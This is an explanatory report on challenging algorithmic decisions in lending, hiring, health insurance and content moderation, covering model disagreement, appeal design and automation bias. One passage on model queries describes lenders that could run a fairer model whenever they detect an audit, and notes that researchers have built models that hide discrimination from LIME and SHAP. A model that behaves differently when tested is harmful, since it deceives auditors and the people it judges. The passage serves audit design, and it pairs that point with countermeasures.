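The applicant's strongest argument is that the missed payment belongs to another customer, because the bank's rule would then give her the 8 points she needs. This argument depends on the rule being sound, but the bank can hardly deny that without casting doubt on every decision it makes with the rule.

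The bank should have to act on this evidence. It may check the rest of the applicant's file before reversing the refusal, because a second error could cancel out the first, but it has no good reason to keep a decision that its own rule would not have produced. The burden of proof is harder to settle. The applicant would need to show that she did not miss a payment, while the bank or a credit bureau holds the record and can trace its source. Once she has credibly denied that the entry is hers, it would be fairer to make the bank or bureau show that it is.

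### A rival model that would have approved her

Suppose instead that the missed payment is genuine. Another model, just as accurate as the bank's, deducts only 1 point for a missed payment and approves at 7 points. The applicant scores 6 − 1 + 2 = 7, so this model would approve her.

This situation, in which similarly accurate models disagree about individuals, is called predictive multiplicity. It arises because developers make many choices, some as arbitrary as the random number that starts the training, and different choices can produce models that fit the data equally well. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for the result. A borrower can reasonably ask why the bank relied on the model that refused her.

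Freiesleben and colleagues argue that disagreement between models can be a ground for contesting a decision. Suppose a bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, and 30 of them approve an applicant. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 30 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. They want lenders to tell applicants how much the models disagree about them.

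The 30% describes the bank's procedure before it picks a model. The applicant wants to know whether the bank was wrong to refuse her. That depends on whether approval was correct, which the split between the models does not settle. If anything, the split favors the bank, since most of the models would refuse her. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) likewise distinguishes whether a medical prediction could have been different (multiplicity) from whether it is correct.

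The bank might also deny that the two models are equally good. The rival model deducts less and requires fewer points, so it approves everyone the bank approves and some others. The two are equally accurate only if half of those extra borrowers default, so that the new mistakes cancel out the corrected ones. A bank that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan has a sound reason to prefer its own rule. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this kind of defence, since their argument applies only where the lender has no good reason to think its model is better.

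A more serious objection is that a great many refused people could point to a rival model that would have approved them. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) trained 500 decision trees of comparable accuracy on the COMPAS data about reoffending. The trees gave conflicting predictions for 48% of the people, and an exhaustive search that found more than two million trees raised the figure to 52%. If one favourable model were enough to overturn a refusal, the bank would in effect have to use the most lenient model it could find for each applicant, and further searching could only make its decisions more lenient.

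Models sometimes disagree less often. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. They built 78 alternative models and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of these people, and most of the disputed cases lay close to the threshold. The models may have had less room to differ partly because the researchers accepted only those that had similar error rates across groups and that never raised a prisoner's risk score for progress in rehabilitation.

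Singh and Castillo then gave each prisoner the most favourable of the 78 results, on the legal principle that doubt should benefit the defendant. They call this a "built-in appeal", because prisoners automatically receive what a successful objection would have won them. Ordinary single models of the same type wrongly flagged 43% of the people who did not reoffend and missed 17% of those who did. Under the lenient policy, these rates were 28% and 31%.

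Singh and Castillo defend this exchange partly because the prisoner is the one harmed by a false alarm. The reasoning is harder to apply to lending, where the bank would lose money on the extra defaults, and harder still to apply to hiring, where reversing one rejection may take the job away from somebody else.

If a rival model disagrees, the bank should therefore be required to review its decision, but not to change it. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest a suitable measure of disagreement, the conflict ratio, which is the share of models in the minority and so never exceeds 0.5. It is 0.3 if 30 of 100 models approve the applicant and 0.01 if only one does. They recommend that deployers involve a human when the ratio is high. If 70 of the 100 models approved her, the ratio would again be 0.3, but the bank's refusal would be much harder to defend, because its own method would usually have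 given her the loan.

The bank and its regulator would first have to agree on which models count as rivals. In one experiment, Frohnapfel and colleagues admitted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, whereas Singh and Castillo stayed within about one point. A lender could fairly decline to answer for a rival that is ten points less accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues would also require the lender to draw the models at random and build them without looking at the applicant's file, so that neither side can choose models that favor it.

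### Evidence the model never considered

Suppose the applicant's file is accurate and no rival model helps her, but she has paid her rent on time for ten years, which the bank's formula doesn't include. If 70% of people with her recorded features repay, 90% of those who also have such a rent history do, and the bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, then her rent records are grounds to overturn the refusal.

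Freiesleben and colleagues base this on the principle of total evidence, set out by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in 1947, which holds that people should judge on everything they know. A professor who accuses a student of cheating would look at the student's early drafts, even though no detection software had used them as input. Overruling evidence is also usually the closest anyone can come to showing that a decision is normatively incorrect. It cannot reveal every mistake, since a borrower who will repay only because she is going to win the lottery cannot prove today that she will repay.

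However, the bank does not know the 90% figure because it has never collected rent records. The applicant therefore has to explain why hers should make enough of a difference, which reverses the usual roles. She also chooses what to send, and may include her receipts but leave out a letter from her landlord about damage to the flat. Other applicants with equally good rent records will remain refused because they did not think to mention them.

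These objections are good reasons not to let applicants overturn a score simply by producing favourable information, but the bank still has a duty to read what an applicant sends and tell her why it was or was not enough. Freiesleben and colleagues think this duty is especially important when a model predicts poorly or its prediction for the person concerned is uncertain. If many applicants send rent records, the bank could test whether these predict repayment and, if so, add them to the formula, which would also help those who never appealed.

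Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express one's point of view fits overruling evidence well, and access to their own data helps people find false entries. The claim that people are entitled to know how far rival models disagree is more speculative, because it relies partly on the GDPR's non-binding preamble, under which organisations should use appropriate statistical methods and minimise errors.

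### Which failures counterfactuals reveal

All of this evidence concerns whether the bank has judged the applicant's creditworthiness correctly. A decision can be correct in this sense and still discriminate, an issue that Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside. Huang and Grote examine discrimination, where counterfactuals are more useful than anywhere else. If a rejected candidate learns that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview", he does not have to prove that he would have done the job well, because his objection is to the use of race. They argue that he should be able to rely on this statement even if some smaller change to his file would also have got him the interview.

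In other cases, the person needs more than the counterfactual. Kyle Behm, the job applicant whose personality test scores counted against him, could have used a statement that a better score would have got him an interview. But he would still have had to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered his score and did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another candidate given the same explanation might have none.

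A candidate may also never receive the counterfactual he needs to show discrimination. Companies usually choose counterfactuals for recourse, so they mention things people can change, while evidence of discrimination involves traits people mostly cannot change. Forbidden factors can also work in combination. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. Checking every combination of two factors takes three tests, and checking every combination of five takes 31, even if each factor has only one alternative value.

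Counterfactuals are less helpful when a generally reliable model fails to fit one person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital's model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man, Yaojun, but would not have done so if he weren't vegan. This pattern is sensible because vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. If the model is right about 95% of people, he has good reason to think he is among the other 5%. The counterfactual showed him which pattern the model had used, but he needed medical knowledge to see that it did not apply to him.

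Counterfactuals are a poor way to find plain errors. In another of the paper's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She would notice the error if the explanation mentioned her debts, but a truthful explanation might mention something else instead. Showing her the file would always reveal the error.

### Should people be able to question the model themselves?

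The bank chooses which counterfactual to send an applicant. If she could enter changed versions of her file into the system, she could test what she suspects instead of relying on what the bank prefers to tell her. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend limited access of this kind. Huang and Grote do too, and the caseworkers they propose would help people work out which facts about themselves are worth testing.

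Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes the most detailed scheme, "counterfactual interrogation". After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the model version that made it. She could try up to 50 changed inputs and see the resulting scores and rankings, but not the model's internal workings. A standard set of 10 to 15 tests would cover characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. If the company had not kept the model, the presumption would be in her favour.

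Stewart gives the example of Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whom a hiring system rejects because she scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. Her score rises to 0.71 when she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, to 0.58 when she changes her name to Michael Gordon, and to 0.69 when she replaces older technologies on her CV with newer ones. She would have grounds for appeal if a change reversed the outcome or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

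Maria's result for graduation year strongly suggests age discrimination. Her result for newer technologies is weaker evidence, because those are different skills and the employer may need them. Stewart accepts that people will argue about which changes ought to be irrelevant, and leaves this to whoever hears the appeal. The test about reversed outcomes is also too generous to people just below a threshold, because a trivial fluctuation could lift them over it. Stewart estimates, from informal tests, that rewording an application without changing its meaning can shift its ranking by 2 to 5 percentile points.

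Queries would show the loan applicant that the missed payment was decisive, but she would still need proof that it was not hers. The queries could not show what a rival model would decide. They also could not show how much ten years of rent payments count, because the model has no field for rent.

Companies worry that people will use queries to game the system. This is a more serious problem when people can change an input without changing what it is meant to measure. Someone who learns that the bank rewards years at an address cannot produce extra years, but a job applicant who learns which phrases raise a CV's score can add them without getting any better at the job. Huang and Grote add that privileged people find it easier to exploit such knowledge, which could increase inequality.

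Stewart replies that Americans have tested landlords with paired applications since 1968 without widespread gaming. This is only a partial precedent, because most of that testing is done by trained testers who are not looking for a home. For fraud detection, where dishonest users have the most to gain from knowing how the system works, Stewart would restrict testing to intermediaries such as licensed representatives.

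Queries can also help someone copy a model. Stewart argues, plausibly, that 50 queries are far too few to reconstruct a model with many interacting features, but a limit of 50 would not protect the bank's formula. The applicant knows that she has 5 points, so she could learn all three weights in three queries by changing one feature at a time. The models that are easiest to explain are therefore also the easiest to copy, which harms a company that sells them.

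Letting users query the system also puts other people's privacy at risk. A user could enter what she knows about a neighbour and find out how the bank would rate him. Huang and Grote warn that answers to queries can also leak sensitive information. Researchers are developing protections, but these work only if the number of queries is limited, which leaves fewer chances to find a mistake. Huang and Grote would set the limit according to what is at stake in the decision.

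A dishonest lender could also cheat by running a fairer model whenever it recognised a test, much as researchers have built models that hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP. Stewart proposes unannounced tests by regulators, compulsory logs that show whether the company handled test queries differently, and penalties if it did. The applicant could also enter her original file unchanged and check that she still gets 5 points, but this would not catch a lender careful enough to make the scores match.

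## What makes an appeal work, and what happens when people use one?

Suppose the loan applicant can prove that the missed payment on her file belongs to another customer. For her proof to help, she has to know that she can appeal, do so in time, and have the proof reviewed by someone with the power to change the decision. Courts and tribunals dealt with these problems long before computers made decisions, and most proposals for appeals against algorithms borrow from them.

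### The parts of an appeal

People need to be told about a decision before they can appeal it. According to *Conceptualising Contestability*, organisations have prevented people from challenging algorithmic decisions by not telling them about the decision, explaining it badly, or not saying how to appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes how public bodies avoid this under administrative law by sending people the decision with instructions for starting a review. Landau and colleagues, whose 17 recommendations for government systems came out of a workshop in January 2024, also want people to be told what they must present. A bank could do this in one sentence: "If you did not miss a payment in March, send us your statement for that month."

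The letter should also give reasons specific enough for her to answer. She then needs evidence to check them, so she should be able to see the entries in her file, and a reviewer should be able to run the decision again. Landau and colleagues therefore want the same inputs to produce the same output at the time of the challenge, which means keeping the old version of the model and its settings. If the bank has retrained its model since the refusal, running her file through the new one won't show whether the old one made a mistake.

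Government agencies often buy their systems from contractors, who may refuse to reveal how the systems work. Landau and colleagues propose that the contract require a contestable system and forbid the contractor from using trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. It seems right to settle this before signing, because an agency has much less bargaining power once it depends on the software.

An appeal also needs a forum, meaning someone who will hear it and is free to disagree with the original decision. For private companies, Abiri would accept an internal appeals unit if it is separate from the people who made the decision and if an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator can hear the case afterwards. Landau and colleagues add that those who decide appeals, including judges in administrative cases, need training in how automated systems go wrong.

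The reviewer also needs a standard of review, the question she has to answer about the decision. If she asks only whether the software worked as intended, the loan applicant will lose, because 5 points is less than 8. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) proposes that she ask whether the organisation followed the relevant rules in this particular case, and that the organisation publish those rules in advance. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) would make the operator prove that the decision was fair, instead of making the person prove that it was unfair.

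For public benefits, Landau and colleagues insist that the standard must come from the law, not the software. Suppose a statute entitles anyone with a "medical necessity" to home care, and an algorithm calculates the hours from a questionnaire. A woman whose epilepsy makes bathing alone dangerous may get too few hours because the questionnaire doesn't cover seizures. She should be able to win an appeal by showing that she needs the care, even if the algorithm processed her answers correctly.

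Deadlines should give people enough time to find documents and advice, and require the organisation to answer while the answer still matters. It also matters a great deal whether the decision takes effect before the appeal is decided. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required officials to hold a hearing before stopping someone's welfare payments, because a person with no other income can hardly wait for a later one.

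A person who wins an appeal needs a remedy. Stewart gives the example of a credit bureau that admits an error but never updates the record. The loan applicant would have the same problem if her bank approved the loan but left the false entry in place, because the next lender would refuse her too. Finally, the organisation should find out whether the same fault has affected anyone else, and correct the system.

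Stewart sorts failed appeals into five types, in which people receive no reasons, reasons without evidence, evidence but no forum, a forum without standards, or a favourable ruling without a remedy. He argues that most research and regulation deals only with the lack of reasons. This is a useful corrective, but his list has no separate category for late notice or short deadlines, which caused much of the harm in Michigan's MiDAS scheme.

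### How much should the law fix in advance?

A legislature can write out all these parts or leave most of them to the organisations that will hear the appeals. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) distinguishes four basic designs, which it calls archetypes, based on two features of a law. The first is whether the law fixes details beforehand, such as deadlines and the contents of a complaint (a contestation rule), or only grants a right and leaves the details for later (a contestation standard). The second is whether the law establishes only a procedure or also the grounds on which a person can win. The paper studies four existing schemes, which fit the designs roughly as follows.

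| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Details fixed in advance** | US copyright takedowns | US credit card disputes |
| **Details left for later** | The GDPR's right to contest | The EU's "right to be forgotten" |

Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can send a platform a notice about, say, a video. To keep its legal protection, the platform must quickly remove the video and tell the person who posted it. That person can send a counter-notice, and the platform must then restore the video after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. The platform never has to decide who is right, so the scheme can handle enormous numbers of disputes. But a false claim can keep a lawful video offline for two weeks.

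The Fair Credit Billing Act lists the errors that a cardholder can dispute, including charges she did not make and goods she never received. She has 60 days to write to the card company, which must acknowledge her letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until then, the company cannot try to collect the disputed amount.

The right to be forgotten lets people ask a search engine to remove results that appear in searches for their name if the information is, for instance, inadequate or no longer relevant. The search engine has to weigh these grounds against the public's interest in the information, and each company can design its own procedure. The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision is even less specific, because it sets out neither the grounds for a challenge nor the steps for making one.

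Credit card disputes are the best model for the loan applicant. Her complaint is about a false entry, which is easy to define in advance, and she would benefit from a fixed deadline and a duty on the bank to investigate. A detailed rule would work less well for a job applicant who claims that a hiring system misjudged his unusual career, because no legislature can list every way to misjudge a career. A sensible law could set fixed deadlines for every appeal, list the errors that must always be corrected, and apply a general standard to other complaints.

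### Does access to evidence decide who wins?

Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, from 2012 to 2025 and from 19 countries. The cases concern employment, credit and insurance, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, public benefits and online platforms. He counted a case as successful if it led to a judgment or injunction for the people affected, a formal finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000. Forty-eight cases were still in progress, leaving 120 completed cases.

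In 109 of these, the challengers had obtained at least some evidence about how the system worked or whom it affected, and 101 succeeded. In the other 11 they had none, and only one succeeded. The quality of the organisation's explanation seemed to make no difference. Among challengers with evidence, 94% won both when the organisation had explained itself in detail and when it had explained nothing. Four challengers received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all lost.

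Evidence of how a system made its decisions can help people challenge them. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup in 2023 because the company's applicant records showed that its hiring software had filtered out older people. Eric Loomis could not find out how the COMPAS tool had weighed the facts behind his risk score, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of the score in his sentencing.

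Challengers with access to evidence won 101 of 109 cases, and those without it won 1 of 11, but we can't conclude that access raises the chance of winning from 9% to 93%. Lawyers often decline cases they cannot prove, so many hopeless ones never reached the survey. Some challengers obtain evidence, discover that the system treated them properly and give up before there is a result to count. Companies often settle when embarrassing documents are about to emerge. A strong case may also persuade a judge to order disclosure and then win for the same reasons, in which case access to evidence is a sign of the case's strength, not its cause.

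The coding adds further uncertainty because Stewart did all of it himself. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he reached the same verdict about access in 47, which shows that he was consistent but not that someone else would agree. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50. People who can say exactly what is wrong are likely to win anyway, so this rule probably widens the gap. The group without evidence is also tiny, with either 11 or 13 resolved cases depending on which of Stewart's tables is used.

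Stewart acknowledges the selection effects and calls his finding diagnostic rather than causal, meaning that it shows the stage at which known challenges fail but can't be used to predict what would happen if everyone received evidence. The better argument for access, which doesn't depend on the statistics, is that a person can't point out a false entry in a file she isn't allowed to see.

The survey also includes eight cases that failed despite evidence. Six of these were against online platforms, and Stewart attributes those six losses to Section 230, a US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Money also matters, as government agencies obtained evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, while people with a private lawyer or no lawyer did not obtain it in 9 of 32.

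### How often people appeal, and how often they win

Few disputes reach a court, so the appeals that organisations handle themselves are more informative. American health insurers publish some of the best figures. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the figures do not separate automated denials from those made by staff.

KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by an American health policy research organisation, examines insurance that people buy through the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied about 85 million claims for treatment by doctors and hospitals in their networks, and customers appealed at least 263,000 of these denials, or roughly 3 in every 1,000. Insurers upheld their decision in 66% of the appeals. Customers took about 4% of the upheld denials to an outside reviewer. In an earlier survey, 40% of insured people believed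 they had a right to such a review.

Patients who appeal do much better in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

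People probably appeal when they have a good case, so the success rate of appeals doesn't show that four in five of all denials were wrong. KFF also points out that some requests may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later, in which case the first decision was reasonable given the evidence available.

The type of appeal may also affect the result. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans. Medicare Advantage is the only one of the three programmes in which a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer when the insurer upholds its own denial. US government inspectors have suggested that this may lead insurers to review their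 denials more closely when patients first appeal. That could explain the higher rate, and it would mean that independent review also helps people whose appeals never reach the reviewer.

Europe has comparable figures for social media, where automated systems do much of the moderation. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, lets users complain to a platform when it removes a post, suspends an account, or leaves up a post they reported. Platforms may not decide these complaints by automation alone. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions in two years and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

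Users can also go to an independent dispute body, usually for free. Appeals Centre Europe is one such body, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions it made in the year to March 2026, taking 65 days on average. When the Centre could see the disputed post, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. But in 7,378 cases, or 72%, the platform never sent the material, and the Centre ruled for the user by default. Counting these default rulings as wins would give users a success rate of 88%, although nobody had examined whether the platform was right in those cases. Suspended users fared worst, as the Centre received the material it needed in fewer than 150 of their more than 5,000 eligible disputes.

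Platforms do not have to follow these bodies' rulings. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, compare what happened after decisions by User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin that employs two of them. TikTok's handling of the content matched the body's conclusion in nearly 90% of cases, and that of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did in about 13%. Although User Rights used the same procedure for both companies, fewer than 7% of the people who complained about Meta got what they wanted, compared with 69% for TikTok. User Rights has an interest in making platforms cooperate, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

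### Why appeals leave most errors in place

Even a good appeal system corrects only a small share of wrong decisions if few people use it. Suppose an organisation makes N decisions and wrongly refuses people in a share e of them. If a share a of the wronged people appeal, and a share s of those who appeal win, the number of errors left is

N × e × (1 − a × s)

If an organisation makes 100,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, it wrongs 2,000 people. If 10% of those people appeal and 80% of the 200 appeals succeed, the organisation corrects 160 errors and leaves 1,840 uncorrected.

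Raising the success rate from 80% to 100% would correct only 40 more errors. Getting more people to appeal would help much more. If half of the wronged people appealed, with the same 80% success rate, 1,200 errors would remain. Clear notice, plain reasons and generous deadlines mainly increase the appeal rate, a, while evidence, a fair forum and a good standard of review mainly increase the success rate, s. Remedies also matter, because the formula assumes that the organisation carries out every ruling. If it carried out only half, 1,920 errors would remain at the original appeal rate.

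The Medicare Advantage figures of 11.5% and 80.7% are close to those in the example, but they describe everyone whose request an insurer denied, whereas a and s describe only the people it denied wrongly, whom nobody has counted. Those people probably appeal more often than others, so the true result may be better than the example suggests. In the HealthCare.gov plans, however, people appeal so rarely that even if those wrongly denied appealed at twenty times the overall rate, most wrongful denials would remain uncorrected.

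The remaining errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Landau and colleagues note that appealing can require complicated paperwork and time away from work or caregiving, and that free legal help is scarce. They want agencies to make appeals equally usable regardless of people's language, income or education. Otherwise an agency may correct only the errors that affect confident, well-advised people.

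Preventing errors avoids much of this difficulty. If better testing halved the error rate to 1%, only 920 errors would remain after appeals. Appeals alone would achieve the same result only if more than two-thirds of wronged people appealed.

### Correcting an error for everyone it affects

An appeal can do more good if the organisation uses it to find other people with the same problem. Suppose half of the 2,000 errors come from one faulty formula, and a successful appeal reveals this. If the organisation corrects the formula and reopens every decision that relied on it, it fixes 1,000 errors, including those that affected people who never appealed.

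Abiri wants organisations to publish regular figures on how appeals have changed individual outcomes and the rules. In Robodebt, such figures would have made it much harder for the department to hide that it was losing appeals but still using its formula. Landau and colleagues also want every system to have an "off-ramp", a way for the agency to stop using it if people turn out to be unable to contest its decisions. They recognise that this is hard once the agency has spent a lot of money on the system, which is a good reason to plan the off-ramp before the spending starts.

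Appeals reveal only some of a system's faults. Landau and colleagues treat a large number of challenges as a warning, but a small number does not show that a system is accurate, since people may not know that they can appeal. An organisation could check by having staff re-examine a random sample of uncontested refusals. Without this check, it has no estimate of e and cannot tell an accurate system from one whose appeal button is hidden.

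People can also challenge a system together. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue that the public needs ways to contest decisions collectively, as a safeguard against errors, exclusion and arbitrary treatment. At the workshop that Landau and colleagues held, a woman with severe disabilities described how hard it was to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after it automated its assessments of need. Disabled people in Idaho had brought a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position, after the state cut their care budgets. The state at first withheld its formula as a trade secret, but a federal court made it disclose the formula and in 2016 held that the state had violated the plaintiffs' right to due process.

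A class action can help people who would never have appealed, and it lets them share the cost of lawyers and statisticians. Political pressure sometimes works too. In Stewart's survey, the only success without evidence came after a public outcry over Californians whom the state had locked out of their unemployment benefits. But class actions and political pressure are slow and depend on many people having the same complaint. They would not help the loan applicant with another customer's debt in her file, so she still needs her own appeal.

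### What appeals cost

Organisations often object that appeals are expensive. Stewart estimates that Americans dispute about 8 million entries in their credit reports each year and that each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle, or $40 million to $80 million in total. Answering a request for personal data under the GDPR costs perhaps €15 to €50. The cost per case is small compared with the loss from a wrongly refused mortgage, but a serious review of a complicated case would cost far more.

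Organisations also have to review the appeals of people whom they refused correctly. Suppose 30,000 of the 100,000 decisions in the example are refusals and 10% of refused people appeal. The organisation then has 3,000 appeals to review, and only 200 come from people it refused wrongly. At €50 each, the reviews cost €150,000, or about €940 for each of the 160 errors corrected. An organisation under pressure to save money will be tempted to shorten the reviews, and reviewers with only a few minutes per case will probably confirm most of the decisions.

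AI may increase the number of appeals. KFF mentions tools that help patients and doctors contest denials, which should help people who would otherwise give up. Landau and colleagues worry about "out-of-control" contestability, in which bots flood agencies with submissions. Charging a fee would reduce the number of appeals, but it would discourage people with little money, including those with a good case.

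The DSA puts most of the cost on platforms, which pay the independent dispute bodies even when the user loses. Eder and colleagues expect this to encourage better moderation, because platforms that make fewer mistakes will face fewer disputes and pay less in fees. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) object that the fees now reward dispute bodies for handling many cases, though they were meant to reward good decisions. A regulator could reduce this problem by checking a sample of each body's rulings and decertifying bodies whose rulings are poor.

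A platform can also save money by making complaints harder to submit. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that people needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach Meta's tool for reporting illegal content. Meta committed to reducing this to two clicks and simplifying complaints about moderation decisions, and the European Commission made these commitments binding on 30 November 2026. Meta has four months to comply.

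## Do explanations help the person who must check the machine?

When the loan applicant appeals, a reviewer at the bank must decide whether the machine made a mistake. Safety-critical systems also depend on people who can overrule the machine, such as a doctor who can reject a suggested diagnosis or a driver who can take the wheel. Lawmakers often assume that an explanation helps these people notice errors, and rules from the US Food and Drug Administration and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, partly rest on the same assumption. Researchers can test this assumption by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong, explaining the advice to only some of them, and counting the errors each group catches.

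### Automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

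Training in the use of AI does not reliably prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group was offered recommendations with planted errors in three cases, and it scored 14 percentage points lower than the group offered error-free recommendations.

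Both experiments compare bad advice with good advice, so part of the gap comes from the benefit of good advice. To measure the harm done by bad advice, researchers also need to know how people do with no advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues included that comparison in a 2023 *JAMA* study of 457 hospital clinicians from 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

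An ordinary model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points when an image explanation showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Models that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. This small difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, and even a benefit of 7.2 points would not have offset the 11.3-point loss.

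According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This was a strong clue, but it only helped clinicians notice that the highlighted area was odd. They still had to conclude that the prediction was unreliable and then make the diagnosis without it.

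### More accurate, or only more trusting?

An explanation can make people more willing to accept advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a machine is right in a share p of cases, and people follow a share a of its correct advice and override a share o of its wrong advice. The share of cases in which they treat the advice properly is

p × a + (1 − p) × o

In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the machine was right in 75% of cases. People who saw only its overall recommendation followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice, so they responded correctly to the advice in 61.8% of cases (0.75 × 67.8 + 0.25 × 43.8). Other participants also saw a separate recommendation for each type of data, with explanations in words. They followed 77.4% of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice, so they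 responded correctly in 66.9% of cases.

The total rose because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice. In 1,000 decisions, the fuller display would prevent 72 needless overrides but let through 21 more of the machine's errors. That might be acceptable for film recommendations. But if a missed error does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a needless override, and in medicine it often does far more, people would do better without the extra information.

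Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had found much the same tendency in a larger study. They noted that in earlier experiments the machine was usually so much more accurate than the participants that they would have done best by always agreeing with it. They therefore chose tasks on which people and machine were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the US law school admission test.

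On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the machine alone 84%. People who saw the machine's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the machine left accuracy at 88%, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. They generally made people more likely to accept the recommendation, whether or not it was correct. On the beer reviews and the law questions, people who saw an explanation of the machine's answer did worse when that answer was wrong.

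Explanations written by language models can have the same effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that they increased reliance on the AI mostly when its prediction was wrong, and did not meaningfully change accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that on a difficult task, people scored 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after then seeing an explanation, which left them more confident. This is bad for appeals, because a reviewer who is more certain of a wrong decision will be harder to persuade.

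### What happens when researchers pool the experiments?

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined experiments with 7,706 participants that compared AI advice with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person given explanations would do better than about 54% of people not given them (50% would mean no benefit). The effect was 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 in the most careful studies, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

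Two larger reviews measure how well people and AI perform together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined 106 experiments and found that the combination usually did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations made no significant difference. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to review 420 newer papers on generative AI and found the same overall pattern, but the gains over unaided people were larger where the AI gave explanations.

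The newer result is encouraging but provides little evidence about catching errors. It compares people who had AI with people who had none, so the studies with explanations may simply have used better AI or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory for similar reasons.

### Radiologists and a language model's reasoning

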